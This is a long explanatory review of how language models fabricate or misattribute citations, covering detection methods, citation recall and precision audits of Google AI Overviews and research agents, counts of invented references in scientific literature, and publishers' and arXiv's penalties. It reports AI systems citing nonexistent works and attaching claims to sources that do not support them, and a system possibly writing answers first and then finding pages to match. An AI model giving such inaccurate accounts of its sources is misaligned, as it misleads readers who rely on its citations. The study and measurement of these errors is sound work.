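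Naser describes the 95.6% as a 5.8-fold improvement over trusting one model, which is too generous because the 16.5% baseline covers only titles that the nine other models never mentioned. Counting repeats, about 58% of everything the models cited matched a record, which is closer to what a user of one model would get. Titles that more than three models named also raise the 95.6% considerably. When exactly three of the ten models agreed, 91.8% of the titles matched a record, and the figure reached 97% only when five or more agreed. Naser did not test the different rule of asking only three models and keeping the titles that all three name.

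Naser's counts may also make both filters look better than they are. If the counts include answers in which models picked papers from a supplied list, some of the agreement comes from copying rather than memory.

Agreement between models also favours famous works. The median paper that the models cited correctly had between 359 and 1,133 citations, depending on the model, while the typical paper in these fields has 50 to 100. Requiring several models to name the same work must favour well-known papers even more, so the filter removes the overlooked papers that some researchers want to find.

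Models can also share errors. The nonexistent article "The art of writing a scientific article", which nearly 400 publications cite, is presumably in many training collections, so several models could cite it consistently across repeated runs. Agreement between related models is especially weak evidence that a reference is real, so it makes sense to choose models from different developers. Of all the titles that GPT-5-mini or GPT-5-nano produced, 54% appeared in both models' output, compared with 15% to 25% for most pairs.

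### The text of the reference alone

Naser also trained a classifier that uses only the reference itself, described by 27 simple properties such as the number of words in the title, the length of the author list and whether the entry contains "et al." The best single property, how recent the year is, has an AUC of only 0.619. A program that combines many small decision trees reached 0.876. References that Naser's database check had rejected listed slightly fewer authors on average than those it had accepted (1.81 against 2.07), and fewer of them contained "et al." (5% against 22%).

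So little information is surprisingly effective, but there are reasons to expect worse results in practice. Models often cite the same famous papers, and Naser does not mention keeping all copies of a title on the same side of the split between training and test data. The training data may therefore have included many of the test references, and 27 measurements are enough to recognise a particular entry.

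A bigger problem is that many of the labels are probably wrong. More than half of the references that Naser counted as hallucinated had narrowly missed the cut-off for a match, and in a check of 75 of these near misses, 71 were genuine. The sample discussed earlier, in which few of the rejected references were genuine, probably left the near misses out. If so, most of the "hallucinated" references are real works with some details wrong. The check was done by a language model with web search, which may have accepted near matches too readily. Still, the classifier has probably learned to spot inaccurate references to real works at least as much as invented ones.

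The program that counts authors and title words had an AUC of 0.876, which is within the range of 0.812 to 0.922 for Chen and colleagues' probes, even though the probes had full access to the model's internal activity. The two tests used different models and different labels, so the figures can't be compared directly. But until somebody runs both on the same references, it is unclear how much a probe detects beyond what is visible in the reference itself.

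Naser then tested the classifier on each model after training it on the other nine. The average AUC fell to 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini. In the two families with both an older and a newer model, the newer model's fabricated references were harder to detect. The AUC fell from 0.893 for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 0.739 for Haiku 4.5, and from 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.888 for GPT-5-mini. A classifier needs new examples for each generation of models, and developers could accidentally remove some of its clues by training models to write fuller author lists.

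### Does the model know?

Agrawal and colleagues write that a model "can be said to 'know'" when it is inventing a reference. In one sense this is fair, because GPT-4's answers about real titles differ from its answers about invented ones, and one can see the difference without looking the titles up.

The answers instead show whether the model has a stable memory of the work. It has no such memory of most invented titles, but it also has none of many real ones, such as the *Handbook of Imaging Materials*. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) similarly argues that a model's internal activity mainly reflects whether it is recalling knowledge, and much less whether the result is true. That would fit the false textbook attributed to Hillier and Lieberman, two authors the model recalled very well.

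A probe that flags an invented reference may be detecting how the entry reads, as Naser's classifier does, rather than what the model remembers. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that when a model has the relevant knowledge, internal signs of a true answer depend mostly on information flowing from the question to the answer. When the model lacks the knowledge, they depend on patterns in the answer itself. Invented references belong mostly to the second case.

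"Knowing" could also mean that the correct details are somewhere in the model while it writes false ones. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for this in eight small models answering short factual questions. When a model did not favour the first token of the right answer, one decoding method could still pick that token out in the middle layers, ahead of similar wrong answers, 23% to 42% of the time. Two other methods gave broadly similar rates but often pointed to different questions, and all three agreed on only 10% to 16% of cases. Ruscio and Thompson therefore warn against treating what they decode as a belief.

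They also artificially strengthened the right first token. The models then began correctly in 83% to 93% of the failed cases but completed the answer correctly in only 31% to 38%. They would presumably do worse on a list of six authors. Strengthening the right token requires knowing the answer in advance, so it can't serve as a remedy.

None of this implies that a model intends to deceive anyone. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is how developers generate text from a model, and that better training may not be necessary, since the same model can often distinguish its real titles from its invented ones. But their check only works on a finished title. An assistant that used it would have to write each reference, query the model in several separate sessions about who wrote the work, and discard any reference that failed, before showing the user anything.

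## How can one test whether the evidence supports the claim?

A checker has to start from the sentence and ask what evidence supports it, because looking up titles does not reveal a citation that does not support its claim or a claim that names no source.

### Citation recall and citation precision

The standard procedure is to split an answer into statements, pair each with the passages it cites, and judge whether those passages *entail* it, meaning that anyone who accepts the passages must also accept the statement. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) asked human judges to put "According to the cited pages" in front of the statement and decide whether the result was correct. A true statement fails this test if the cited page doesn't contain it. The paper requires a source for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic",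 and exempts only things like questions to the user.

Two measures summarise the verdicts. They share their names with the measures for detection tools but count different things.

- **Citation recall** is the share of statements that their citations, taken together, fully support.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. A citation that supports only part of a statement counts if the statement's citations support it fully together and none does so alone.

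Suppose an assistant gives a four-sentence answer to a question about citation errors. Source A is the review by Baethge and Jergas, source B is the study of science journals by Smith and Cumberledge, and source C is Simkin and Roychowdhury's paper on copied misprints.

| Sentence | Cites | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| "In medical papers, 16.9% of citations are inaccurate." | A | Yes |
| "The rate has not improved since the 1980s, and a study of general science journals found 25%." | A, B | Yes, A supports the first half and B the second |
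| "Only a fifth of doctors read the papers they cite." | C | No, C is about citations of a physics paper |
| "Studies show that these errors harm patients." | None | No |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so citation recall is 50%. Three of the four citations count, so citation precision is 75%. Deleting the citation of C would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 50%. The "studies show" sentence contains no citation, so it lowers recall but doesn't affect precision, and an evaluation that reports only precision won't detect stock phrases like this one.

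The search assistants that Liu and colleagues tested in 2023 had almost the same scores as this example, 51.5% and 74.5%. Their study used 34 human judges. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) automated the procedure with a model trained to recognise entailment. Its results matched human judgements 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. More recent evaluations mostly use a general-purpose model as the judge.

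### Two audits of one product

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) and *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) both audited Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. One audit found four times as many unsupported statements as the other.

| | Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
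| Questions | 55,393 trending searches, of which 7,583 produced an overview | 3,611 health questions from a test for chatbots |
| Units | 98,020 single facts | 12,175 statements with citations |
| Checked against | All pages that the overview cites | The pages cited for that statement |
| Judge | Grok 4.1 Fast, a general language model | HallOumi, a classifier built for this task |
| Unsupported | 11.0% | 52.9%, or 43.3% after correction |
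| Agreement with people | 98 of 100 verdicts | 81 of 100 verdicts |

Question difficulty can't explain much of the gap, although Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were harder. Even for their simplest questions, the uncorrected share of supported statements was only 52.2%, against 46.3% for the most complex. Health was also the best-supported of the 19 topics in the other audit, at 94.8%, though that figure comes from only 74 overviews.

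The methods probably matter more. A typical overview in the first audit cited eight pages, and a fact is more likely to appear somewhere in eight pages than in the one or two attached to its sentence. Longer statements also fail more easily, since a statement containing two facts, each with an independent 89% chance of support, has a 79% chance of being fully supported. Nobody can say how much each difference contributes until somebody runs both methods on the same overviews. The second audit's method is more relevant to a reader who clicks on the link beside a sentence.

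Most of the unsupported facts in the first audit (7.0% of all facts) were missing from the cited pages. For another 2.7%, a page contradicted the overview. For example, one overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to the source, the spacecraft would loop around it without entering lunar orbit. For the remaining 1.4%, the pages disagreed with one another. The total of 11.0% may be too high because the program did not read social media or video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful fact in the overviews that cite them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

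In one failure from the health audit, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages advised this.

### How far to trust the judge

The corrected figure in the health audit depends on 100 statements that people also checked. The human coders found support for 67 and HallOumi for 54. They disagreed on 19, and in 16 of those only the people found support. HallOumi had therefore recognised 51 of the 67 supported statements (76%) and wrongly accepted 3 of the other 33 (9%). If the true share of supported statements is x, HallOumi should report

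0.76x + 0.09(1 − x)

It reported 0.471, so x is about 0.57. Because the sample is so small, the share of unsupported statements could be anywhere from 31% to 55%.

Agreement on 81 of 100 statements could also be partly due to chance. If two judges guessed, with one finding support 67% of the time and the other 54%, they would agree on about 51. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this: (81 − 51)/(100 − 51) = 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

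Unlike HallOumi, which was too strict, other judge models are too lenient. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a judge model agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, the model rated the claim as fully supported and the researchers did not. The measured share of unsupported claims can therefore be too high or too low, and checking one judge against human ratings reveals little about another.

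It also matters whether a figure refers to statements or to whole answers. In the first audit, 11.0% of the facts lacked support, but 58% of the overviews contained at least one such fact. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, found that 50% to 90% of models' answers to medical questions were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery cite what appears to be the same 50% to 90% range as a share of statements. If so, the source does not support their claim, because the range refers to whole answers.

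In the preprint of *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), doctors confirmed 105 of the judge's 110 "unsupported" verdicts. The judge therefore raised few false alarms, but this sample can't show how many unsupported statements it accepted.

### Supported is not the same as correct

Agnoli and colleagues also had a judge model grade the overviews against criteria written by doctors. The grades had almost no correlation (0.01) with the share of supported statements, and overviews without citations scored as well as those with them. One possible explanation they give is that the system may write an answer first and then look for pages to match it.

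Gao and colleagues compared answers written from retrieved sources with answers that had citations added afterwards. When ChatGPT answered factual questions from five retrieved passages, it gave 40.4% of the expected short answers and had a citation recall of 73.6%. When it answered from memory and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, it gave 38.3% of the expected answers, but citation recall fell to 26.7%. The answers were almost as good, but a reader could verify far fewer of them. The model dates from 2023, so only the difference between the two methods is still of interest.

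### Research agents

A research agent runs many searches and combines the results into a long report. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write such reports on 130 questions, then checked whether each cited link worked, whether the page was relevant, and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of citations supported the claim. A reader who opens a link and finds a relevant page has therefore learned little about whether it supports the claim.

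When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the drop to information overload, but their counting rule may have contributed. They apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so one misplaced link can count as several failures. They calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but don't report how often they agreed with it.

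An earlier audit, *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), found an even wider range. It put 303 questions to public search and research systems and measured the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported. That share was 12.5% for GPT-5's research mode and 97.5% for Perplexity's.

The second figure, that 97.5% of relevant statements had no support, is hard to believe. Perplexity's reports had about six citations each, and the same audit rated 58% of them accurate, or three or four per report. Yet if the second figure were right, only about one report in six would contain a supported relevant statement. Nearly all the accurate citations would then have to belong to statements the judge had classed as irrelevant.

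*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan et al., 2026) traced errors in three open-source systems to the component that introduced them. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the component that assembles the report. About 31% of that component's errors were claims that its input did not support. In the rest, the information was in the input but the citation was missing or incomplete. A failed check therefore doesn't always mean the model invented the claim.

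Components that summarised a single document made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences, compared with 17% to 93% for the others. Hirsch and colleagues tried instructing the assembling component to avoid uncited information, and giving it original excerpts instead of another component's notes. These changes raised citation recall by about five percentage points. Their automatic labels matched human labels for 38 of 50 sentences.

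### Finding claims that name no source

The simplest way to find vague attribution is to search for a list of phrases and check whether a reference follows, but this can miss cases. *Signs of AI writing*, a guide by Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup, lists "Industry reports", "Observers have cited" and "Some critics argue" among the words to watch, yet neither of its own examples contains any of them. One states that a musician's compositions "have been described as exploring conceptual themes", citing the musician's own website. The other calls a river "of interest to researchers and conservationists".

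A classifier can learn less obvious wording from examples. Wikipedia's editors have long tagged such phrases as "weasel words", and in 2010 the computational linguistics conference CoNLL held a shared task in which teams competed to build programs that find sentences containing them. The tags are imperfect training data because editors may never have examined an untagged sentence.

Other programs predict whether a statement needs a citation and ignore its wording. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed people and 11 models pairs of Wikipedia sentences, all flagged by editors for some fault, and asked which of the two should have a citation. People chose sentences tagged "citation needed" 58.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Ten of the models chose them more often than people did, with Llama 70B the highest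 at 74.8%. That is 16 percentage points above the human rate, or 27% in relative terms, the figure given in the abstract.

Ando and Harada attribute the difference to Wikipedia's presence in the training data. But human editors added the tags, so the models may have been agreeing with experienced editors rather than with the study's participants. Only one participant judged each pair, so the study can't show how often people disagree with each other.

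Models chose sentences with numbers as needing a source less often than people did. People chose them 61.9% of the time, GPT-5 61.6% and Mistral Small 48.0%. A checker built on such a model could miss statistics that readers want to verify.

Participants chose vague sentences, a category that includes those tagged for weasel words, 44% of the time, averaged over comparisons with the seven other categories. This was the lowest rate for any category, so readers may be least inclined to ask for a source when the wording is vague.

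### Why the phrase does not identify the writer

WikiProject AI Cleanup warns that human writing can show every sign in its guide, since models learned from human text, including Wikipedia. The weasel phrases in the 2010 competition came from human editors. Vague attribution is not among the three signs that justify deleting a page quickly.

Even if models did use such phrases somewhat more than people, one occurrence would be weak evidence that a model wrote the text. Suppose that a model wrote half of a set of texts, and that "studies show" appears in 20% of the model's texts and 15% of the human ones. The model would then have written 20 of every 35 texts containing the phrase, so finding it would raise a reader's estimate that the model wrote a text only from 50% to 57%.

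### Repairing "studies show"

Asking a model to name the studies behind "studies show" can make matters worse, because the reply needs authors, a title and a year, which the model may have to invent. The conversation already contains the claim that studies exist, so a reply that names some fits it better than one that names none. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Schwartz similarly asked ChatGPT for an argument first and then for cases to support it.

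Nobody seems to have measured how often the question produces an invented source. A model that can search may find a real study, but the guide warns that newer chatbots also attach vague claims to named sources that don't contain them, in which case an unsupported citation replaces the unnamed source.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. A writer who finds "studies show that one citation in six is inaccurate" in a draft can answer all three in four steps.

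1. **Name the study.** Search for the claim in a database, without assuming that it is true. If a model suggests a title, treat it as a lead.
2. **Find it.** Check the authors, title and venue against the publisher's record. Here the search leads to the review by Baethge and Jergas.
3. **Read the passage.** Compare the population, the number and the strength of the wording. The review covers medical journals, and individual studies varied widely. The sentence should become "In medical journals, about one citation in six is inaccurate, according to Baethge and Jergas, who pooled 46 studies."
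4. **Otherwise, drop the phrase.** If no study turns up, or if the one that does says something else, delete "studies show". Then decide whether the remaining claim can stand without a source. A common observation may be able to, but a percentage can't.

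## How many invented references reach the scientific literature, and what stops them?

Some writers skip these steps, and their invented references reach print. In May 2026, two research teams published audits that tried to count these references. Both covered PubMed Central, a large open archive of biomedical articles, but one team's rate was about 65 times the other's.

### An estimate from titles that match nothing

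*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Most came from three preprint sites, where authors post papers before peer review: arXiv for physics, mathematics and computing, bioRxiv for biology, and SSRN for the social sciences, law and the humanities. The rest came from a 10% sample of recent articles in PubMed Central.

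Their program found 95.1% of the titles in two large indexes. After a language model removed non-academic sources and repaired badly split titles, 1.54% still had no match, and a search of Google Scholar reduced that share further. Some of the remaining titles belonged to real works that no index listed, so Zhao and colleagues counted as inventions only the increase in unmatched titles above the share seen before 2023, when few authors used language models. The share was fairly stable until late 2022 and climbed most steeply from mid-2024.

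Suppose 50 of every 10,000 references matched nothing in 2021 and 77 matched nothing in August 2025. The excess is 27, or 0.27% of all references. If nothing else has changed, about 27 of the 77 are invented, so each unmatched reference has a 35% chance of being invented. The method can give a sound total, but it doesn't show which 27 are invented or provide evidence against any particular author.

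The table gives the estimates for August 2025.

| Collection | Invented references, as a share of all | Number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Almost two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central. The SSRN count looks odd because, at a rate of 1.91%, 767 invented references imply only about 40,000 references that month, while the SSRN papers in the audit have 26.8 million in total. Perhaps few of the latest papers had reference lists on record. If the count is wrong instead, the yearly total may be too low.

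The total also assumes that genuine works did not become harder to match. Recent papers cite recent works, which an index may take months to list. That delay would inflate the excess in the last months of the data. Zhao and colleagues report that other versions of the analysis gave similar results. The excess is also larger where authors seem to use language models more. Across arXiv subfields, its correlation with signs of machine-written abstracts is 0.44, so those signs account for about a fifth of the variation.

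Other features of the method make the total too low. It misses invented titles that closely resemble real ones, and it treats as real any title that several papers cite, even if Google Scholar has no record of the work itself.

Most affected papers have a few invented references among many real ones. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by only 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues therefore reject the idea that a few bad actors are responsible. Their conclusion fits arXiv and PubMed Central better than SSRN, where the share of papers with at least half unmatched grew by 2 points. If those papers had reference lists of average length, they would account for about half of SSRN's excess unmatched references.

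### Why the *Lancet* audit found so few

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues looked for fabricated references. They looked up each reference's PubMed identifier and compared the details of the record with those of the reference. They used several filters to remove false alarms from the mismatches, then searched four databases for the remaining works and classed any work found in none of them as fabricated. In a sample check, the system's precision was 91%.

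Of 97.1 million references in articles from January 2023 to February 2026, 4,046 were fabricated. They appeared in 2,810 papers, 2,564 of which had only one or two. In a 2025 paper on a technique in urological surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were invented, all on the paper's narrow subject and attributed to real urologists. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

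Topaz's overall rate is 0.0042% of references, against the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for the same archive. Part of the gap comes from the dates, because Topaz's rate is an average over three years, most of them before the steepest rise. In the last quarter of 2025 there were 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Each paper had about 39 references that the team could check, which gives a rate of about 0.013%. Matching the periods shrinks the gap from 65-fold to about 21-fold.

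The choice of references probably explains most of the remaining gap. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), the team excluded the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier. A nonexistent work has no identifier of its own, so the audit could catch an invented reference only if a person or a program had given it another paper's identifier. Most invented references were therefore presumably excluded. To close the gap completely, about 1.2% of the excluded references in late 2025 would have to be fabricated, which is high but believable for a group that contains most of the invented ones.

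The filters may also have removed some real fabrications. Practical Neurology notes that the validation estimated precision but not recall, so nobody knows how many the system missed. The teams' definitions matter less, since both asked whether a work with the cited title exists. But a citation that heavily rewords a real paper's title adds to Zhao's excess, while Topaz's filters may have cleared it because its identifier led to a recognisable record.

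A third count is closer to the higher estimate. For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) worked with the company Grounded AI, whose software ranked some 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked. The reporters checked the top 100 by hand and found that 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist.

That is about one publication in 62, and the true rate could be higher because nobody checked the other 3,900 by hand. The sample covered all subjects, and the reporters had no figure from before 2023 to subtract, so some of the 65 may contain human errors. Still, the rate is seven times Topaz's for the same year. Topaz's count is best read as a minimum. It is also good evidence of growth, because the team used the same method throughout.

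### Two counts of conference papers

Growth is just as steep in computational linguistics. Of the 295 papers in which Sakai and colleagues confirmed a false reference, 20 appeared in 2024 and 275 in 2025. The share of affected papers rose from 0.28% to 2.59%, and reached 3.7% at EMNLP, the last of the six conferences they examined. Workshops, which tend to have lighter review, accounted for about half of the cases at the two earlier conferences of 2025, but at EMNLP nearly 70% were in the main programme or its companion volume, Findings.

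Papers contained invalid references before ChatGPT appeared, so recent counts need a baseline for comparison. In their archive study, Xu and colleagues found at least one invalid reference in 604 of 56,381 papers on AI and computer security, or 1.07%. In 118 of the 604, the only fault was wrong details in a reference to a real work. The yearly rate stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, hardly changing when ChatGPT appeared, then jumped to 1.61% in 2025.

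If the rate had stayed at its earlier average of 0.89%, about 130 of the 14,607 papers from 2025 would have had an invalid reference, but about 235 did. By Zhao and colleagues' reasoning, language models would account for the difference, roughly 105 papers, about one in six of the 604. Xu and colleagues suspect software agents that draft whole sections with little supervision, but acknowledge that the timing alone can't prove it.

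### Who cites them, and who gets the credit

Inexperienced authors cite invented works more often. Zhao and colleagues compared papers with invented references to others from the same field and period, and counted what each paper's last author had published by 2022. Last authors whose papers had invented references had published 62% less on arXiv, 73% less on SSRN and 27% less in PubMed Central. On SSRN, 51% of them had published nothing before.

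People working alone or in small teams also had higher rates. These results overlap, since the last author of a one-person paper is its only author, while the last author of a biomedical paper often heads a laboratory. But counting other authors instead gave similar results.

By 2025 these authors were publishing about as much as the comparison group. Relative to that group, their output had nearly doubled on arXiv and tripled on SSRN. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models help inexperienced or careless researchers write more papers, which would multiply the errors.

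The author names in invented references are often invented too. They were 22.2% less likely than names in genuine references to match a real researcher. Those that did match belonged to people with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations, and slightly more often to men. One would expect this if models fill the author field with names that were common in the training text.

The genuine references in affected papers also favoured prominent researchers. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that models influence far more citations than the invented ones. But inexperienced authors may cite prominent researchers more often even without a model's help.

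Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, that a dental journal had cited him, but he did not recognise the reference. According to Naddaf and Quill, its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but it listed *Nature* as the journal and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. An author of the dental paper blamed a suggestion from a language model. The journal corrected the entry two months after Cabanac reported it.

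### Moderators, editors and reviewers

ArXiv's moderators screen submissions with automated tools, but they don't systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, 78.8% of all invented references were in manuscripts that the moderators accepted.

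If both figures describe the same period, the rejected manuscripts contained about 6% of all references but 21% of the invented ones. Moderation seems to stop invented references mostly by rejecting papers that have other faults.

Journals removed few of the invented references from the papers they accepted. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Rates of invented references were lowest in the top tenth of journals by impact and highest in the bottom tenth, with no clear trend in between.

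The 85.3% leaves out preprints that journals turned down, and rejection may be the stronger filter. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a journal of political economy, told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month because of fake references. The head of Grounded AI said its tool flags ten times as many citations in submissions as in published work. He sells the tool, and editors may have rejected many of those papers for other reasons, but the same pattern appears on arXiv.

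In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 76.7% of peer reviewers said that they did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. Only 30 people answered as reviewers, so even if these volunteers were typical, the first figure could be anywhere from 59% to 88% among reviewers generally. Of all 94 respondents, 41.5% admitted copying formatted references without checking them, and 91.5% thought that authors bear the main responsibility for accuracy.

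Few papers with invented references are corrected after publication. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected, which leaves about 45 that had been corrected. Publishers have acted in some extreme cases. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, mentions a machine learning book that Springer Nature retracted because it could not verify 25 of the 46 references.

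### Rules and penalties

ArXiv has one of the strictest rules. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computing section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked output from a language model. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence" for a ban, such as hallucinated references or a chatbot's remarks left in the text. After the year, arXiv will take an author's work only if a peer-reviewed venue has accepted it.

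ArXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a somewhat milder practice to CERN Courier (2026). Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement, and arXiv requires peer-reviewed work only in some cases, typically for three submissions. It normally holds all co-authors responsible, but if a paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, it leaves the main sanction to the collaboration. Sigurðsson said the ban enforces existing standards.

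AI conferences reject papers for invented references. For ICLR 2026, GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000 in about 1,000 manuscripts. Naddaf and Quill report that the chairs rejected every paper in which they confirmed a hallucinated reference, but would not say how many they rejected. Reviewers for ACL's 2026 conference caught many such papers, but ACL still removed over 100 others after accepting them.

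EMNLP's *Call for Main Conference Papers* (2026) goes further by letting the organisers reject without review a submission with hallucinated citations, and bar all its authors from the 2026 and 2027 conferences. GPTZero, which supplies the checker, says that it examines every entry in every bibliography and that senior committee members verify the flagged ones.

NeurIPS (2026) tells authors they are responsible for their references and must verify citations. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* says NeurIPS and ICLR regard hallucinated citations as grounds for rejection or retraction.

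Journal publishers allow more discretion. Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions with hallucinated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the conclusions stand. For published papers, Springer Nature issues a correction if the authors can document what went wrong and show that the rest is sound. Two ethicists, David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, want to treat invented references as research misconduct when they serve as data, as they do in a literature review, where an invented study is equivalent to an invented measurement.

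### Objections to the penalties

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce its ban. Staff have to judge each case and answer appeals, and if they pursue only a few, the ban won't deter many people. The August 2025 estimate for arXiv supports his objection, since it would mean about 1,700 cases in that month if each affected paper contained two invented references.

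Sakai and colleagues object to automatic penalties because an author may have copied a false reference from a database in good faith. They would ask for a correction when a paper has only a few false references, and they point out that reviewers accepted these papers for their substance. NeurIPS likewise told Fortune that authors may have given a model a partial description of a source and asked it for a formatted reference.

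ACL took the opposite view and called nonexistent references a violation of its ethics policy whether a person or a machine wrote them. An author cannot have read a nonexistent work, so ACL does not need to establish where the reference came from. ArXiv's rule is harder to apply fairly because arXiv punishes authors for failing to check a model's output. An untraceable reference may have come from Google Scholar, so it is not by itself incontrovertible evidence that the author used a model.

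The ban will also fall hardest on authors without a publication record, who are the most likely to cite invented works and probably the least able to get a paper through peer review to regain access. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin nevertheless welcomes the ban, because she sees its main targets as paper mills, businesses that sell papers and authorship. Topaz's team found signs of such mills, including 11 papers in one surgical journal that shared the same two core authors and together contained 15 fabricated references.

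### Is there any sign that the rules work?

No published count covers the months since arXiv announced its ban. Zhao's estimates stop at August 2025, and Topaz's audit ends in February 2026. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026), relaying an article in *Nature*, reported that arXiv banned a group of authors in May over hallucinated references, but this doesn't show that the rate of invented references has fallen. In the same report, Dietterich said that arXiv was testing moderation tools based on language models but was far from using them.

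In October arXiv also limited authors to two submissions a month, to relieve its nearly 300 volunteer moderators. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that submissions had reached 40,363 in September, almost double the number two years earlier. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that they rose again in October, to about 42,000. The limit is meant to reduce volume, so we can learn little about references from these figures, but it hasn't yet given moderators more time per paper. Natalie Khalil, who founded a company that sells AI peer review, warned that papers rejected by arXiv will move to other sites.

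Researchers could test the ban's effect by repeating Zhao's analysis for the months before and after May 2026, on arXiv and on preprint sites whose rules did not change. If the rate of invented references fell only on arXiv, the ban would be a likely cause, but if it fell everywhere, better models and search tools would be a more likely explanation.

Better tools could prevent many invented references. Tay describes a common design for academic search assistants. The software retrieves records from an index and labels them, the model cites only by label, and an ordinary program rejects any label that isn't in the retrieved set. The program then writes the reference from the stored record, so the model can't make up a title.

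Tay checked 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, and found no fabrications. With a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The tools' design also can't prevent a model from citing a real paper for a claim that isn't in it.

### Will future models learn the false references?

Zhao and colleagues warn that developers train models on the same open-access papers, so future models will learn the invented references in them. Xu and colleagues raise the same concern. Neither team tested it, and what is known about how models learn references suggests that the direct effect will be small.

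Most invented references presumably appear in only one paper. Models can barely reproduce real papers that have been cited once or twice, so they are unlikely to memorise an invented reference that appears only once. Such references do increase the share of facts that occur only once in the training text, and in Kalai and Vempala's theory that share sets a minimum rate of invention. But if 0.39% of references are invented, they can raise the share by at most 0.39 percentage points, and current models invent references far more often than that even without this effect.

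References that people copy are a greater risk. Google Scholar counts 220 citations of the "AugMix" paper under the wrong title, so a model could well learn that title. To measure the effect, researchers could plant invented references in training text, some once and others 10 or 100 times, and see which ones the model repeats.

Contaminated databases may do harm sooner than contaminated training data. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of nonexistent papers that Google Scholar lists only because other papers cite them. A search assistant can retrieve such a record and cite it. Zhao's program also treats a title as real once several papers have cited it, so the count misses invented references that spread widely enough.
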